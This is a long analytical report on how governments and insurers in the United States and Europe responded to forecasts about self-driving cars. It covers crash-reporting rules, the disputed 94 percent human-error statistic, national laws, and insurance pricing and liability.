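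The administration kept mandatory crash reporting but narrowed it. From June 2025, companies had five days rather than one to report serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed towing. NHTSA also made it easier for American-built vehicles to get exemptions for research and demonstrations, and in August it granted one to Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals.

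For 2026 the department planned to rewrite several standards that assume a human driver, including those for gear selectors, windshield wipers and lights. Early in the year, House Republicans took up a new SELF DRIVE Act. It would raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer and prevent states from setting their own performance rules. For the first time, federal law would also require companies to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to use.

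### Where the 94 percent figure came from

Officials of both parties justified their support for self-driving cars by citing the lives the cars could save. More than 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, and the U.S. Department of Transportation wrote the following year that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error." The figure seemed to imply that replacing drivers with computers would prevent most of those crashes.

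*Futuramas of the present* (Braun and Randell, 2020) traces the figure's history. In the 1970s, Indiana University researchers investigated crashes in one small part of the country. They concluded that human error was definitely a cause of at least 64 percent of crashes and probably a cause of about 93 percent. They also found probable environmental causes in 34 percent and probable vehicle faults in 13 percent. The percentages total more than 100 because a crash can have several causes.

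NHTSA later ran a national survey with a different method, sending investigators to crash scenes from 2005 to 2007. They gave each crash a single "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent. Suppose a driver glances at the dashboard and hits someone crossing an unlit road half a mile from the nearest crosswalk. The critical reason would be the driver's inattention, even though a streetlight, a crosswalk or a lower speed limit might have saved the pedestrian.

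NHTSA's own summary of the survey, published in 2015, warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Officials often ignored this warning. In 2016, Mark Rosekind, who then ran the agency, said human choice or error "caused" 94 percent of crashes, ITS International reported. In 2017, the U.S. Department of Transportation called human error the "major factor" in 94 percent of fatal crashes, although most of the crashes in the survey were not fatal.

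Braun and Randell make the more radical criticism that researchers who sort causes into driver, vehicle and environment can never find that the cause is a transportation system built around fast, heavy machines. In their view, cars could equally be called a probable cause of every car crash. This is true but not much help to an official choosing between a streetlight and a sensor, because it gives no indication of how many deaths either would prevent. Their objection to the coding method is more useful, because a figure that records only the last thing to go wrong cannot show how many crashes would remain without a human driver.

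In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the same national survey to estimate that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they had perfect perception and eliminated drunk, tired and distracted driving, but otherwise drove as people do. To prevent most of the others, the cars would also have to be programmed to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for example by slowing down near parked cars. The number of lives saved therefore depends on how companies design the cars, which regulators could influence.

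In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the independent National Transportation Safety Board, publicly criticized the transportation department for using the figure, arguing that it excused road designers and carmakers. The department removed it from NHTSA's website soon afterward. Also in January, the department adopted a national strategy based on the Safe System approach, which accepts that people will make mistakes and aims to design roads and vehicles so that those mistakes aren't fatal.

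### The case for releasing imperfect cars

The RAND Corporation, a research organization, made a more careful argument for early deployment. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all short-term comparisons and all long-term ones. Over 30 years, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

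The reason is easy to see from a simplified calculation. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, multiplied by the share of miles that self-driving cars cover, multiplied by how much safer they are. With 37,000 deaths a year:

| Share of miles | How much safer than people | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 37 |
| 10% | 50% | 1,850 |
| 50% | 90% | 16,650 |

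Almost all the benefit comes after self-driving cars are both common and very safe. Releasing them early saves many lives only if it helps them reach that point sooner, by letting companies learn from more driving or by getting people used to the cars. If engineers could learn as much from supervised tests and simulation, delaying release would cause few extra deaths.

Early crashes might also turn people against self-driving cars. In this calculation, a backlash that delayed the conditions in the last row by one year would lead to 16,650 more deaths, as many as the conditions in the first row would prevent in 450 years. The argument for early release therefore depends on how people react to the first deaths, which nobody could know in 2017.

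A regulator would also have had trouble applying the 10 percent rule, because comparing death rates takes so much driving. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a company's self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death for it to be 95 percent confident that they were no worse than human drivers. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of doing that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the distance, and showing that they were 10 percent better would take far longer.

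Bailey and Erickson (2019) object in *Selling AI* that this kind of argument compares self-driving cars with doing nothing. They quote Rosekind, who told a conference in 2016 that "we can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect". They reply that the United States was already making its roads safer, since total road deaths had peaked in 1972 and then fallen thanks to seat belts, airbags, better roads and stricter laws. Minnesota, an early adopter of the Safe System approach, reduced its road deaths by 40 percent over ten years. Other changes may have contributed to that decline, but it shows that large gains were possible without self-driving cars.

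They also criticize companies for implying that the cars could prevent all 1.25 million road deaths a year worldwide, when many of the most dangerous roads have no lane markings for the cars to follow. Bailey and Erickson report that after a driver using Autopilot died in California, Tesla said about 900,000 fewer people would die each year if every car were as safe as a Tesla. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that needed human supervision, so Tesla was defending it with a promise usually made for self-driving cars.

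The comparison can leave out the benefits of technology that helps human drivers, such as automatic emergency braking. In its 2013 statement, NHTSA said it would decide within a year whether to consider requiring the braking systems. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to install them voluntarily, but the agency did not issue a binding rule until April 2024, and it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, nearly ten times the figure in the first row of the table. The promise of self-driving cars may not have caused the delay, since rules often take years for other reasons. But an official who expects computers to replace drivers soon has less reason to hurry a rule that helps drivers brake.

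### Arizona and California

Because the federal government required little, companies could choose among states based on their rules. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an order in August 2015 telling state agencies to do whatever was necessary to support testing of self-driving cars. Companies needed no special permit. From March 2018, they could run cars with nobody inside after certifying in writing that the cars would obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system failed.

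California had required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. A company had to train its test drivers, carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, report every crash and publish a yearly count of the times a driver had to take over. It needed further permits to remove the driver, to offer the cars to the public and to charge for rides.

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a $150 state permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person was supervising. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and said California "puts the brakes on innovation". Three months later Uber applied for the California permit and got it, although its departure had looked like a warning that states insisting on rules would lose companies.

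Arizona gained from its approach at first. Waymo opened its first commercial service near Phoenix in December 2018 and let the public ride without a safety driver there in 2020. But by November 2025, Waymo had roughly 1,000 of its 2,500 robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles, and about 500 in Phoenix. California has more potential riders, and Waymo's headquarters are there, so the state's rules may still have driven away some business, but they did not keep the industry out. Legislators therefore have good reason to doubt claims that companies will leave if a state requires crash reports.

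California could also suspend a company's permits, as it did with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a serious crash in October 2023. Permissive states could intervene too. Arizona suspended Uber's testing after the fatal crash in 2018, but it had much less information about the cars beforehand.

In 2025 California proposed extending its approach to self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which it had previously barred. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains, for example, that police may direct a truck off the freeway onto a route its system can't handle, so the company has to plan how the truck will stop safely. Officials were writing safety rules for a technology they expected to arrive, and the same rules would allow it to operate.

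### What companies promised

Companies made their most confident forecasts between 2015 and 2018, when federal officials were writing the first guidance. In a typical forecast, Lyft predicted that self-driving fleets would carry most of its passengers by 2021.

| Company | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | In 2016, promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021 | Argo AI, the company it backed to develop them, closed in 2022 |
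| Tesla | In 2016, promised that a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed the date; began a small robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with employees on board |
| General Motors | In 2017, planned a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022; stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
| Waymo | In 2018, planned to order up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | About 400,000 paid rides a week in early 2026 |

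The three carmakers in this table missed their dates by years or never launched. Waymo came closest, but in early 2026 it gave about 57,000 rides a day, 6 percent of the number it had talked about in 2018. It was then operating in six metropolitan areas, planned to enter many more, and aimed to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

That would make robotaxis an ordinary way to travel in parts of several cities, but they remain a tiny part of American driving. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, about as far as Americans together drive in 20 minutes.

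Foxx was right that new technology would arrive, but the dates that made it seem urgent were mostly wrong. Officials had years to develop tests and standards, although in 2016 they worried that the cars would outpace NHTSA's ability to regulate them. NHTSA still had no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive when the 2025 framework appeared, nine years after the department called for quick action.

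By the end of 2018, several companies were clearly behind schedule, and Chao herself said that year that the cars did not yet exist. Officials who had postponed standards because the technology was moving too fast could have used the extra time to write some, but the department kept to voluntary guidance until 2021.

### What moved the rules

NHTSA's biggest change of direction before 2017 happened under one president, Obama. In 2013 it advised states to allow only testing, and by 2016 it was promising to remove obstacles. The forecast for the technology changed over the same period, and officials cited it openly, so the technology's promise probably influenced them. But companies were also lobbying hard and the cars were improving, so the documents can't show how much the belief that self-driving cars would arrive contributed by itself.

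Changes of administration fit the later record better. The cars did not change much between September 2016 and September 2017, but the department dropped its request for advance reports and stopped asking companies to say whether they fell short of its guidance. Officials made reporting compulsory soon after Biden took office and relaxed the requirement soon after Trump returned. All three administrations expected the technology to succeed, but they disagreed about how much companies should have to disclose.

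Crashes had limited influence on federal policy. The Trump administration kept its voluntary approach after the 2018 death in Arizona. Crashes may have mattered more when officials were already inclined to act. By 2021 NHTSA had investigated a series of crashes involving driver assistance, and its order covered both that technology and self-driving cars. This is an interpretation, since a handful of documents and three changes of president are too few to support a statistical finding.

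Once the reporting requirement existed, it was hard to remove. An administration that wanted to cut regulation and said it was in a race with China narrowed the order but did not repeal it. By then, companies had made reporting part of their routine work, and some were using the results in their advertising.

### Whether light rules were right

Supporters of light rules can now point to a good safety record. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and matching its trips to comparable human ones is difficult, but the differences are large enough that modest errors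 would not reverse them.

If NHTSA had required approval before use in 2016, it would have had no good test to apply, and Waymo's service might have started years later. This is a strong argument against such a requirement, but a weaker one for voluntary reporting. The best evidence that the cars are safe comes from Kusano and colleagues, who took their data on Waymo's crashes from reports that NHTSA made compulsory in 2021, under one of the few binding rules it adopted. Waymo also grew fastest in California, which had required crash reports from the start.

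The record also comes from only one company, Google, which had worked on its cars for more than a decade before it let the public ride without a safety driver. Uber and Cruise operated under the same federal rules with much worse results. Those light rules let a careful company proceed, but they did not make the others equally careful.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show how many deaths they prevent. At the average American rate, people driving the same 127 million miles would be involved in crashes that killed one or two people. Even if Waymo's cars had prevented all of those deaths, allowing them to operate would so far have saved one or two lives, about as many as the Uber crash took. They have prevented many more injuries than that, and most of the lives they might save are in the future, as in RAND's scenarios.

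Waymo has a good record, but in 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video of one case appeared, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. The recall did not require NHTSA to delay the service, but it did require someone outside the company to notice the problem and a regulator with the power to demand answers.

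## How European governments acted on the same forecasts

European officials heard the same forecasts about self-driving cars as American officials and repeated many of the same promises, but Germany and the United Kingdom wrote stricter national rules than the United States. This suggests that believing the technology was coming did not determine how governments regulated it.

### What officials promised in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom

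In *Governance cultures and sociotechnical imaginaries of self-driving vehicle technology* (2020), Mladenović, Stead and colleagues compared 28 official documents from 2013 to 2019, including strategies, laws and codes of practice. Eleven came from Finland, eleven from the UK and six from Germany. They looked for explicit goals and for assumptions in the wording and images.

Officials in all three countries linked self-driving cars to economic growth and international competition. The British government promised to become "a world leader in shaping the future of mobility", while Germany's transport ministry recalled that Germans had invented the motor car. Finnish officials treated growth through new technology as a condition of national survival. The countries differed more in what they proposed to do:

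| | Finland | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A remote operator can be the responsible road user | Existing motor insurance covers crashes | Cars must carry a data recorder; maximum liability doubled |
| Public trials | Allowed on the whole road network | Allowed under a code of practice | Test beds on several types of road, one shared with France |
| Data | Share it to create new services; settle privacy later | Protect it from hackers | Protect privacy and give drivers control |
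| Citizens | Consumers who follow the rules | Resilient users | People who need protection |

Mladenović and colleagues warn of three of Wyatt's kinds of technological determinism. Talk of an international race encourages the justificatory kind by making a technology seem necessary for unquestioned benefits. In the methodological kind, people carry over assumptions from older technologies without examining them. The researchers also saw a risk of the normative kind in all three countries, because officials expected citizens to use the cars or perhaps resist them, but not to help decide what they were for.

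The researchers drew these conclusions by interpreting documents. They did not count how often each idea appeared or interview the officials, so they cannot show what anyone believed. Their comparison is better evidence that governments with similar hopes made different rules.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In late 2016 the science and technology committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, took evidence on driverless vehicles. In *Building the UK vision of a driverless future*, Tennant, Howard and Stares (2021) analyzed all 108 documents from the inquiry, from the call for evidence to the government's response. They sorted 3,350 paragraphs about road vehicles by theme, using 64 codes.

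The evidence came from 85 written contributors and 20 witnesses who appeared in person. Insurers and lawyers supplied the most text, followed by academics and businesses. Twelve of the written contributors represented government departments or agencies, and many others depended on government money for their work on the vehicles. No major carmaker took part, perhaps because several had just answered a separate government consultation. Six submissions came from members of the public.

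The committee had asked whether the government was doing enough, given the economic opportunity and the possible public benefits. Only 362 paragraphs, about a tenth of the total, discussed whether self-driving vehicles should happen at all:

| View of self-driving vehicles | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Highly desirable | 181 |
| Inevitable | 100 |
| Open to challenge | 80 |

Contributors discussed risks more often than benefits, but mostly as problems to solve so that the vehicles could be used. In fifteen written submissions, contributors pointed out that human error plays a part in most collisions, usually citing the same 94 percent figure that American officials used.

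Tennant and colleagues conclude that the inquiry presented a driverless future as both desirable and inevitable. The counts support the claim about desirability better, because only 3 percent of the paragraphs called the vehicles inevitable, although these came from 43 different documents. The remaining evidence for inevitability is that people seldom asked whether the vehicles should come. But people who are asked how to prepare for a technology will mostly write about that.

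Who took part also mattered. The six members of the public who volunteered evidence wrote only 62 of the paragraphs, but 16 of those, about a quarter, challenged whether the technology was desirable, compared with 2 percent in the evidence as a whole. Six people cannot represent the country, but the committee might have heard more doubt if more members of the public had taken part. One committee member, Lord Hennessy, worried that the inquiry would attract "evangelists for the future".

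The main omission was other ways to reach the same goals. Tennant and colleagues point out that investing in public transportation could improve access and reduce pollution without any automation. A witness complained that air quality, physical activity and social inequality got less attention than economic growth. The committee took up part of this criticism in its final report, where it reminded the government that there were other ways to reduce road casualties and found little hard evidence for the predicted economic benefits.

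### Trials in Norway

Norway passed a law in December 2017 that allowed companies to test self-driving vehicles on public roads with a permit. *Promise of the obsolete* (Haugland and Skjølsvold, 2020) examines 62 responses to the draft law. Business groups and public transport companies wanted a flexible law that would not "hamper an approaching technological development". Groups representing cyclists, blind people and taxi drivers raised concerns about how the vehicles would affect them. Only a motorcyclists' union and one private individual asked what society would gain from the tests and who would pay for them.

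Norway's transport plan described two possible futures for self-driving cars, one in which people shared clean vehicles and another in which they mostly owned their own. It said the outcome depended on choices made at the time. But the government did not say which future it preferred, and left companies to learn through trials.

The first of these trials took place near Stavanger in 2018. After 1,800 hours on a closed track, a six-seat bus began serving two stops along 1.2 kilometers of public road. It ran at no more than 12 kilometers an hour at first and always had an operator on board. To protect the bus, the road's speed limit was lowered from 50 to 30 kilometers an hour and speed bumps were added. Drivers still overtook it dangerously, and the old limit was soon restored.

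The companies running the trial concluded that future buses would have to go faster. One of them, the public transport company Kolumbus, then suggested a top speed of 50 to 60 kilometers an hour when a European project was drawing up requirements for new vehicles. Slowing the rest of the traffic instead would also have made the road safer for pedestrians. This choice affects everyone who uses the road, but here it came up as a technical lesson from a trial.

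At the end, the companies judged the bus unfit for the job because it was slow and performed badly in the weather. Two of them moved on to new projects with self-driving buses. Haugland and Skjølsvold observe that nobody had decided beforehand what would count as failure. In this case the law was ready before the bus was, so they also reject the common complaint that law lags behind technology.

Norway plans to write permanent rules after learning from the trials. *Driverless, not thoughtless?* (2026) criticizes this plan for assuming that officials can find out how the vehicles work first and decide what they are for later. The Stavanger bus supports the criticism, because the companies were already helping to set requirements for the next generation of vehicles. If Collingridge was right, those requirements will be harder to change by the time the government decides what the vehicles are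 for.

### Germany's acts of 2017 and 2021

In 2017 Germany became one of the first countries to pass a national law letting drivers hand over control to an automated system. A driver could turn away from the road while the system was on, but had to stay alert enough to take over promptly when the system signaled, or when it was obviously no longer working properly. The car had to record the time and place of each handover between driver and system. The law also raised the maximum liability for deaths and injuries in a crash caused by the automated system from €5 million to €10 million.

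Germany, like Norway, passed its law before the technology was ready. Its vehicle authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system for use under these rules in December 2021, more than four years later. At first the system worked only on motorways, at up to 60 kilometers an hour.

A second act, passed in 2021, allowed cars with no driver at all in approved areas. The manufacturer needs an operating permit from the federal vehicle authority, and the operator needs the state's approval for each area. A person must supervise the vehicle remotely and be able to switch it off, but the vehicle must also be able to stop safely without help. In an unavoidable crash, its software must not choose between people based on personal characteristics. That rule follows the advice of an ethics commission the government had set up before the first act.

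Germany therefore removed legal barriers and added safeguards in the same laws. This fits the prediction that people who believe only that a technology will arrive stop trying to restrain it while still protecting against its harms. But it isn't strong evidence, because Germany's carmakers wanted permission to sell these systems and may have accepted the safeguards in exchange.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

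The British government began with a voluntary code for trials in 2015. Two years later the finance minister, Philip Hammond, predicted fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021. The cars did not arrive by then, but the government used the time to prepare a law. The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland spent four years reviewing the subject, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024.

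The act requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them. A car has to pass several checks, as the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains:

1. The authorities test the type of vehicle against technical standards, a step known as type approval.
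2. The transport secretary decides whether the car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and authorizes it if so.
3. Once the car is in use, a regulator can demand data and impose penalties, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents.

The standard is stricter than it may sound, because the average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 5 percent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the careful rate (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10). A self-driving car that matched a careful driver would have 31 percent fewer crashes per mile than the average.

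In June 2026 the department proposed ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and not shifting risk onto any one group of road users. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had wanted a standard higher than careful and competent driving. The department rejected this, saying that nobody had defined a higher standard, that a draft United Nations regulation also used careful and competent driving, and that asking for more would delay cars that might save lives. It also rejected a numerical target because small fleets could not produce enough data to test it, a problem that RAND's researchers had quantified.

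The argument about delay depends on how safe the cars turn out to be in Britain. The department relied partly on Waymo's results in American cities, but acknowledged that one company's results might not apply to others.

Much of the act was not yet in operation in the fall of 2026. Permits for driverless passenger services became available in May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From January 2027, companies will be barred from marketing driver assistance as "self-driving". The government expects to complete the framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a minister's letter. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that a 2018 law, mainly about insurance, let ministers list cars that could drive themselves, but that they had listed none by June 2026.

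London's first paid rides in self-driving cars began on September 3, 2026, with a human in the driver's seat. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve had licensed the cars under the ordinary rules for private hire vehicles, which require a driver who is legally responsible for the trip. At that point, no company had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London.

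### Why the rules differed

All of these governments expected self-driving cars, but some wrote stricter rules than others, so the expectation alone did not determine how strictly they regulated. Even in a small sample, a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove a fixed link. This conclusion holds only if officials believed what they published, and the expectation may still have had a weaker effect. Germany and Britain, for example, might have written even stricter rules if nobody had told them they were in a race.

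The most convincing explanation for the difference is the law each government started with. In the United States, a self-driving car with ordinary controls was already legal, so an official who thought the cars were inevitable could welcome them by leaving the law alone. In Europe, an authority has to approve each new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and traffic law generally assumed that every car had a driver. A German official with the same belief therefore had to change the law, which gave ministries, legislators and privacy regulators a chance to attach conditions.

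This explains why European governments wrote laws, but not what they put in them. Finland and Norway also had to decide what to allow, and both gave companies a lot of freedom to run trials. Local traditions probably explain some of the differences. German law was already strict about personal data and had long made a vehicle's owner liable for most crashes, even when the owner wasn't at fault, so the recorder and the higher liability limits extended familiar rules. The British act closely follows a long review by lawyers whose job was to find gaps in the law.

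A country's car industry may have affected what kind of rules it adopted more than how strict they were. Germany's 2017 act suited manufacturers of expensive private cars that would still have a driver. Britain wanted to attract investment, and a clear route to approval may do that as well as light rules do. Norway has no large car industry to protect, yet *Changing oil* (Haugland, 2020) found that Norwegian policy also justified self-driving vehicles mainly by expected economic gains. Because there are so few countries and several of these conditions occurred together, nobody can measure how much each one contributed.

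The governments also acted at different times. Britain passed its act after the Uber and Cruise crashes, when legislators knew more about what could go wrong than American officials had in 2016. But Germany wrote its first safeguards before either crash, so hindsight cannot be the whole explanation.

### From whether to how

The belief that self-driving cars were coming may also have limited what governments discussed. British and German officials argued about liability, data and safety standards, but few asked whether their countries needed the cars. Haugland and Skjølsvold make the same point about Norway, where people took automated transport so much for granted that they asked only how to get the most from it.

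*A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles* (Cohen, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who hear that the technology will simply arrive tend to put off asking what it is for. In an earlier article, *Warning*, Cohen (2019) called this attitude "technological fatalism", but he thought governments supported trials mainly for fear of missing out on the economic gains, which is closer to the rival argument. He also argued that trials are not neutral, because each one makes adoption easier. In Norway, for example, the first permit for a public bus trial took three months, but later applicants could reuse the same documents and waited two to four weeks.

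A government that doesn't ask whether a technology is needed may overlook cheaper options. In the small town of Sauda, Kolumbus had been running full-size diesel buses with an average of 1.5 passengers. It tried a service that people could book by phone or online, in which software planned the routes and a person drove. The company saw this partly as preparation for driverless buses, since the driver's pay was more than half the cost of running a bus. Some employees thought the Stavanger trial should also have started with human drivers, to find out whether people wanted the service before testing the technology.

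The British government expects self-driving cars but still plans to use other safety measures. Its road safety strategy, published in January 2026, includes self-driving cars but relies mainly on the Safe System approach to meet its target of reducing deaths and serious injuries by 65 percent by 2035.

British law also lets cities refuse driverless passenger services. The national government issues the permits, but it cannot issue one for London unless Transport for London, the city's transport authority, agrees. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called the cars "potentially a very imminent prospect" but found considerable uncertainty about many of their claimed benefits. The committee wanted any operator to show how it would protect passengers, serve disabled people and work with emergency services. It also doubted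 that safety results from American cities would hold in London.

The committee's members expected the cars soon but still treated permission as something London could withhold, since the law requires the city's consent. The two respondents who questioned the purpose of Norway's trials could not withhold permission. London's power will protect people only if the authority is prepared to refuse a weak application. In October 2026, the authority had not yet published its criteria or said when it would.

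## How insurers treat a technology said to be coming

An insurer that refuses to cover a robotaxi company can have much the same effect as a city that refuses it a permit. Britain and nearly every American state require a car to have insurance or other proof that someone can pay for a crash. Insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, so they have good reason to check a forecast before acting on it.

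### How an insurer prices a risk

To set a premium, an insurer starts with how often claims occur (frequency) and how much the average claim costs (severity). If 5 of every 100 cars have a claim each year and the average claim costs $14,000, the expected cost is $700 per car. If 30 percent of each premium goes to staff, commissions, taxes and profit, the insurer has to charge $1,000 to have $700 left for claims.

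The price also depends on who is liable. If the maker of a car's software has to pay half the cost of its crashes, the owner's insurer expects to pay only $350 and can charge $500.

An insurer can't set a premium from a forecast that self-driving cars will arrive. Even if it were certain that a million of them would be on the road in 2030, it would know only how many policies it might sell. If it can't tell whether 1 or 10 of every 100 cars will have a claim each year, the right premium could be anywhere from $200 to $2,000. If it charges $1,000, fleet owners who know their cars are safe will look for a better price, and the insurer will be left insuring the dangerous cars.

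Insurers also need to know whether losses will come one at a time or all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance of making a $100,000 claim in any year. The expected cost is $1,000 per policy a year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer will have about 100 a year and very rarely more than 130, so $13 million will nearly always be enough to pay a year's claims.

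Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the 1 percent is the chance of a fault that affects them all. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but about once a century it owes $1 billion. The expected cost is still $1,000 per policy, but the insurer now needs $990 million on top of the $10 million it collects to cover expected claims. If investors want 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, their return adds about $7,900 to each premium. The extra $3 million needed when claims are unrelated would add only $24.

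### The forecasts of 2015

In *Marketplace of change* (2015), the accounting and consulting firm KPMG predicted that self-driving cars would shrink the business of insuring private cars. In its main scenario, crashes per car fell by 80 percent by 2040, while the average cost of a crash rose from almost $14,000 to about $35,000 because cars would contain more expensive parts. With one-fifth as many crashes, each costing two and a half times as much, the expected crash cost per car would halve.

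KPMG also expected commercial fleets and manufacturers' product liability policies to account for more of the remaining losses, so annual losses on private cars would fall from about $125 billion to less than $50 billion. Two years later, KPMG's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Could Shrink Auto Insurance Sector By 71 Percent* (2017) extended the forecast to 2050.

American insurers collected about $200 billion in premiums for private cars in 2015 (PropertyCasualty360, 2016) and $358.8 billion in 2024 (Carrier Management, 2025). That increase of about 80 percent is more than twice the rise in consumer prices. The 2015 figure covers only the 25 largest insurers, so the true increase may be somewhat smaller. Premiums grew another 5.6 percent in 2025, according to CollisionWeek's *Progressive Closes Gap with State Farm* (2026).

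Allstate blamed an early surge in premiums on an increase in crashes in 2015 and 2016 (Claims Journal, 2019). A much larger surge followed the pandemic. *Why car insurance costs have soared* (Domonoske, 2025) reported an average increase of 55 percent since February 2020. Premiums have recently begun to fall, and were 4 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to official data charted by the commentator Dror Poleg. Robotaxis drive far too few miles to have caused this decline.

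KPMG's scenario runs to 2040, so these figures don't refute it, but self-driving cars are already behind its timetable. KPMG expected fully self-driving cars to become more common by about 2020 and every new car to have the technology by 2025. An insurer that cut its prices in 2015 to match the forecast would have collected less in premiums just as crashes increased.

Few insurers seem to have acted on forecasts that driverless cars were coming. KPMG's *Automobile insurance in the era of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports a survey of senior insurance executives whose companies collected almost $85 billion in car insurance premiums. Eighty-four percent expected driverless cars to reduce the frequency of claims, but 97 percent expected little or no effect on their business within five years. Sixty-eight percent said their company had set aside none of its operating budget to prepare, and another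 29 percent said less than 1 percent. Nearly three-quarters considered their company unprepared.

This survey is the most direct evidence of how insurers responded to forecasts that self-driving cars were coming. It suggests that they cared more about when the cars would arrive than whether they would. Among those who had not hired outside help, 64 percent said the effects were too far off. An American car insurance policy usually lasts a year or less, so an insurer can wait until claims fall before cutting its prices. KPMG replied that retraining staff and changing computer systems would take years, which is a reason to start before the data arrive. But KPMG also sold advice on how to prepare, and the percentages suggest that it questioned only about 31 people.

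### Who pays when a self-driving car crashes

British insurers did more to prepare the law for self-driving cars. Ordinary motor insurance pays for damage a careless driver causes, but a self-driving car may not have a careless driver. A pedestrian hit by such a car might have to sue the manufacturer and prove that the car's software was defective, which could take years.

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the car's insurer pay first. An injured person can claim from the insurer, as after an ordinary crash, and so can the person in the driver's seat if the car was driving itself. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) explains that the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, including the makers of the vehicle and its software. If the injured person was partly to blame,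 the insurer pays less. It can also refuse to pay an owner who was injured because they failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety, but it must still compensate other people.

This rule settles who pays the victim, but the insurer still has to estimate how much it will recover from manufacturers. If it expects $700 in claims per car and recovers 60 percent, its final cost is $280. If it cannot prove what went wrong, it may recover nothing, which is one reason insurers kept asking for data. In 2016 the chief executive of Thatcham Research, the British insurers' vehicle research center, wanted future legislation to ensure that insurers could find out whether the driver or the car had been in control.

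Insurers were still asking for access to data when Parliament debated the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act. Insurance Times' *Data warning issued as Automated Vehicles Bill passes through Parliament* quotes an industry representative who called this access "critical". *Insurer Requirements for Automated Vehicles* (2024), by Thatcham Research and the Association of British Insurers, went further and set requirements for how the cars should avoid collisions, hand control back to a person, resist hackers and keep working throughout their lives. In December 2025 the government asked for evidence on insurance and data as part of its work on the new rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation*.

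The 2018 act partly fits the idea that people who expect a technology to arrive will turn to protecting others from it. The government hoped to have fully self-driving cars on the road by 2021, and the act was meant to compensate their victims quickly. But insurers also had a commercial interest. The ABI's adviser Ben Howarth said the plan was "based on proposals made by the industry" (ABI (2017)). If victims had claimed from manufacturers instead, more of the business might have moved from motor insurance to product liability. In KPMG's American survey, 58 percent of executives expected carmakers to become major providers of vehicle insurance.

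Nobody knows yet how well the rule works, because although it came into force in April 2021, ministers had listed no cars for it to cover by June 2026. Lawyers for injured people also think the rule is too narrow. In response to the government's request for evidence, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL, 2026) argued that the act would not give all victims a fair route to compensation.

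### What the first claims showed

Robotaxis have now produced some of the loss data that insurers lacked in 2015. In September 2023, Waymo announced a study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers (Waymo, 2023). They counted claims for injury to other people or damage to their property over 3.8 million miles of driverless travel in San Francisco and Phoenix. Swiss Re compared these with claims against human drivers who lived in the same zip codes. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for the human drivers, and no injury claims.

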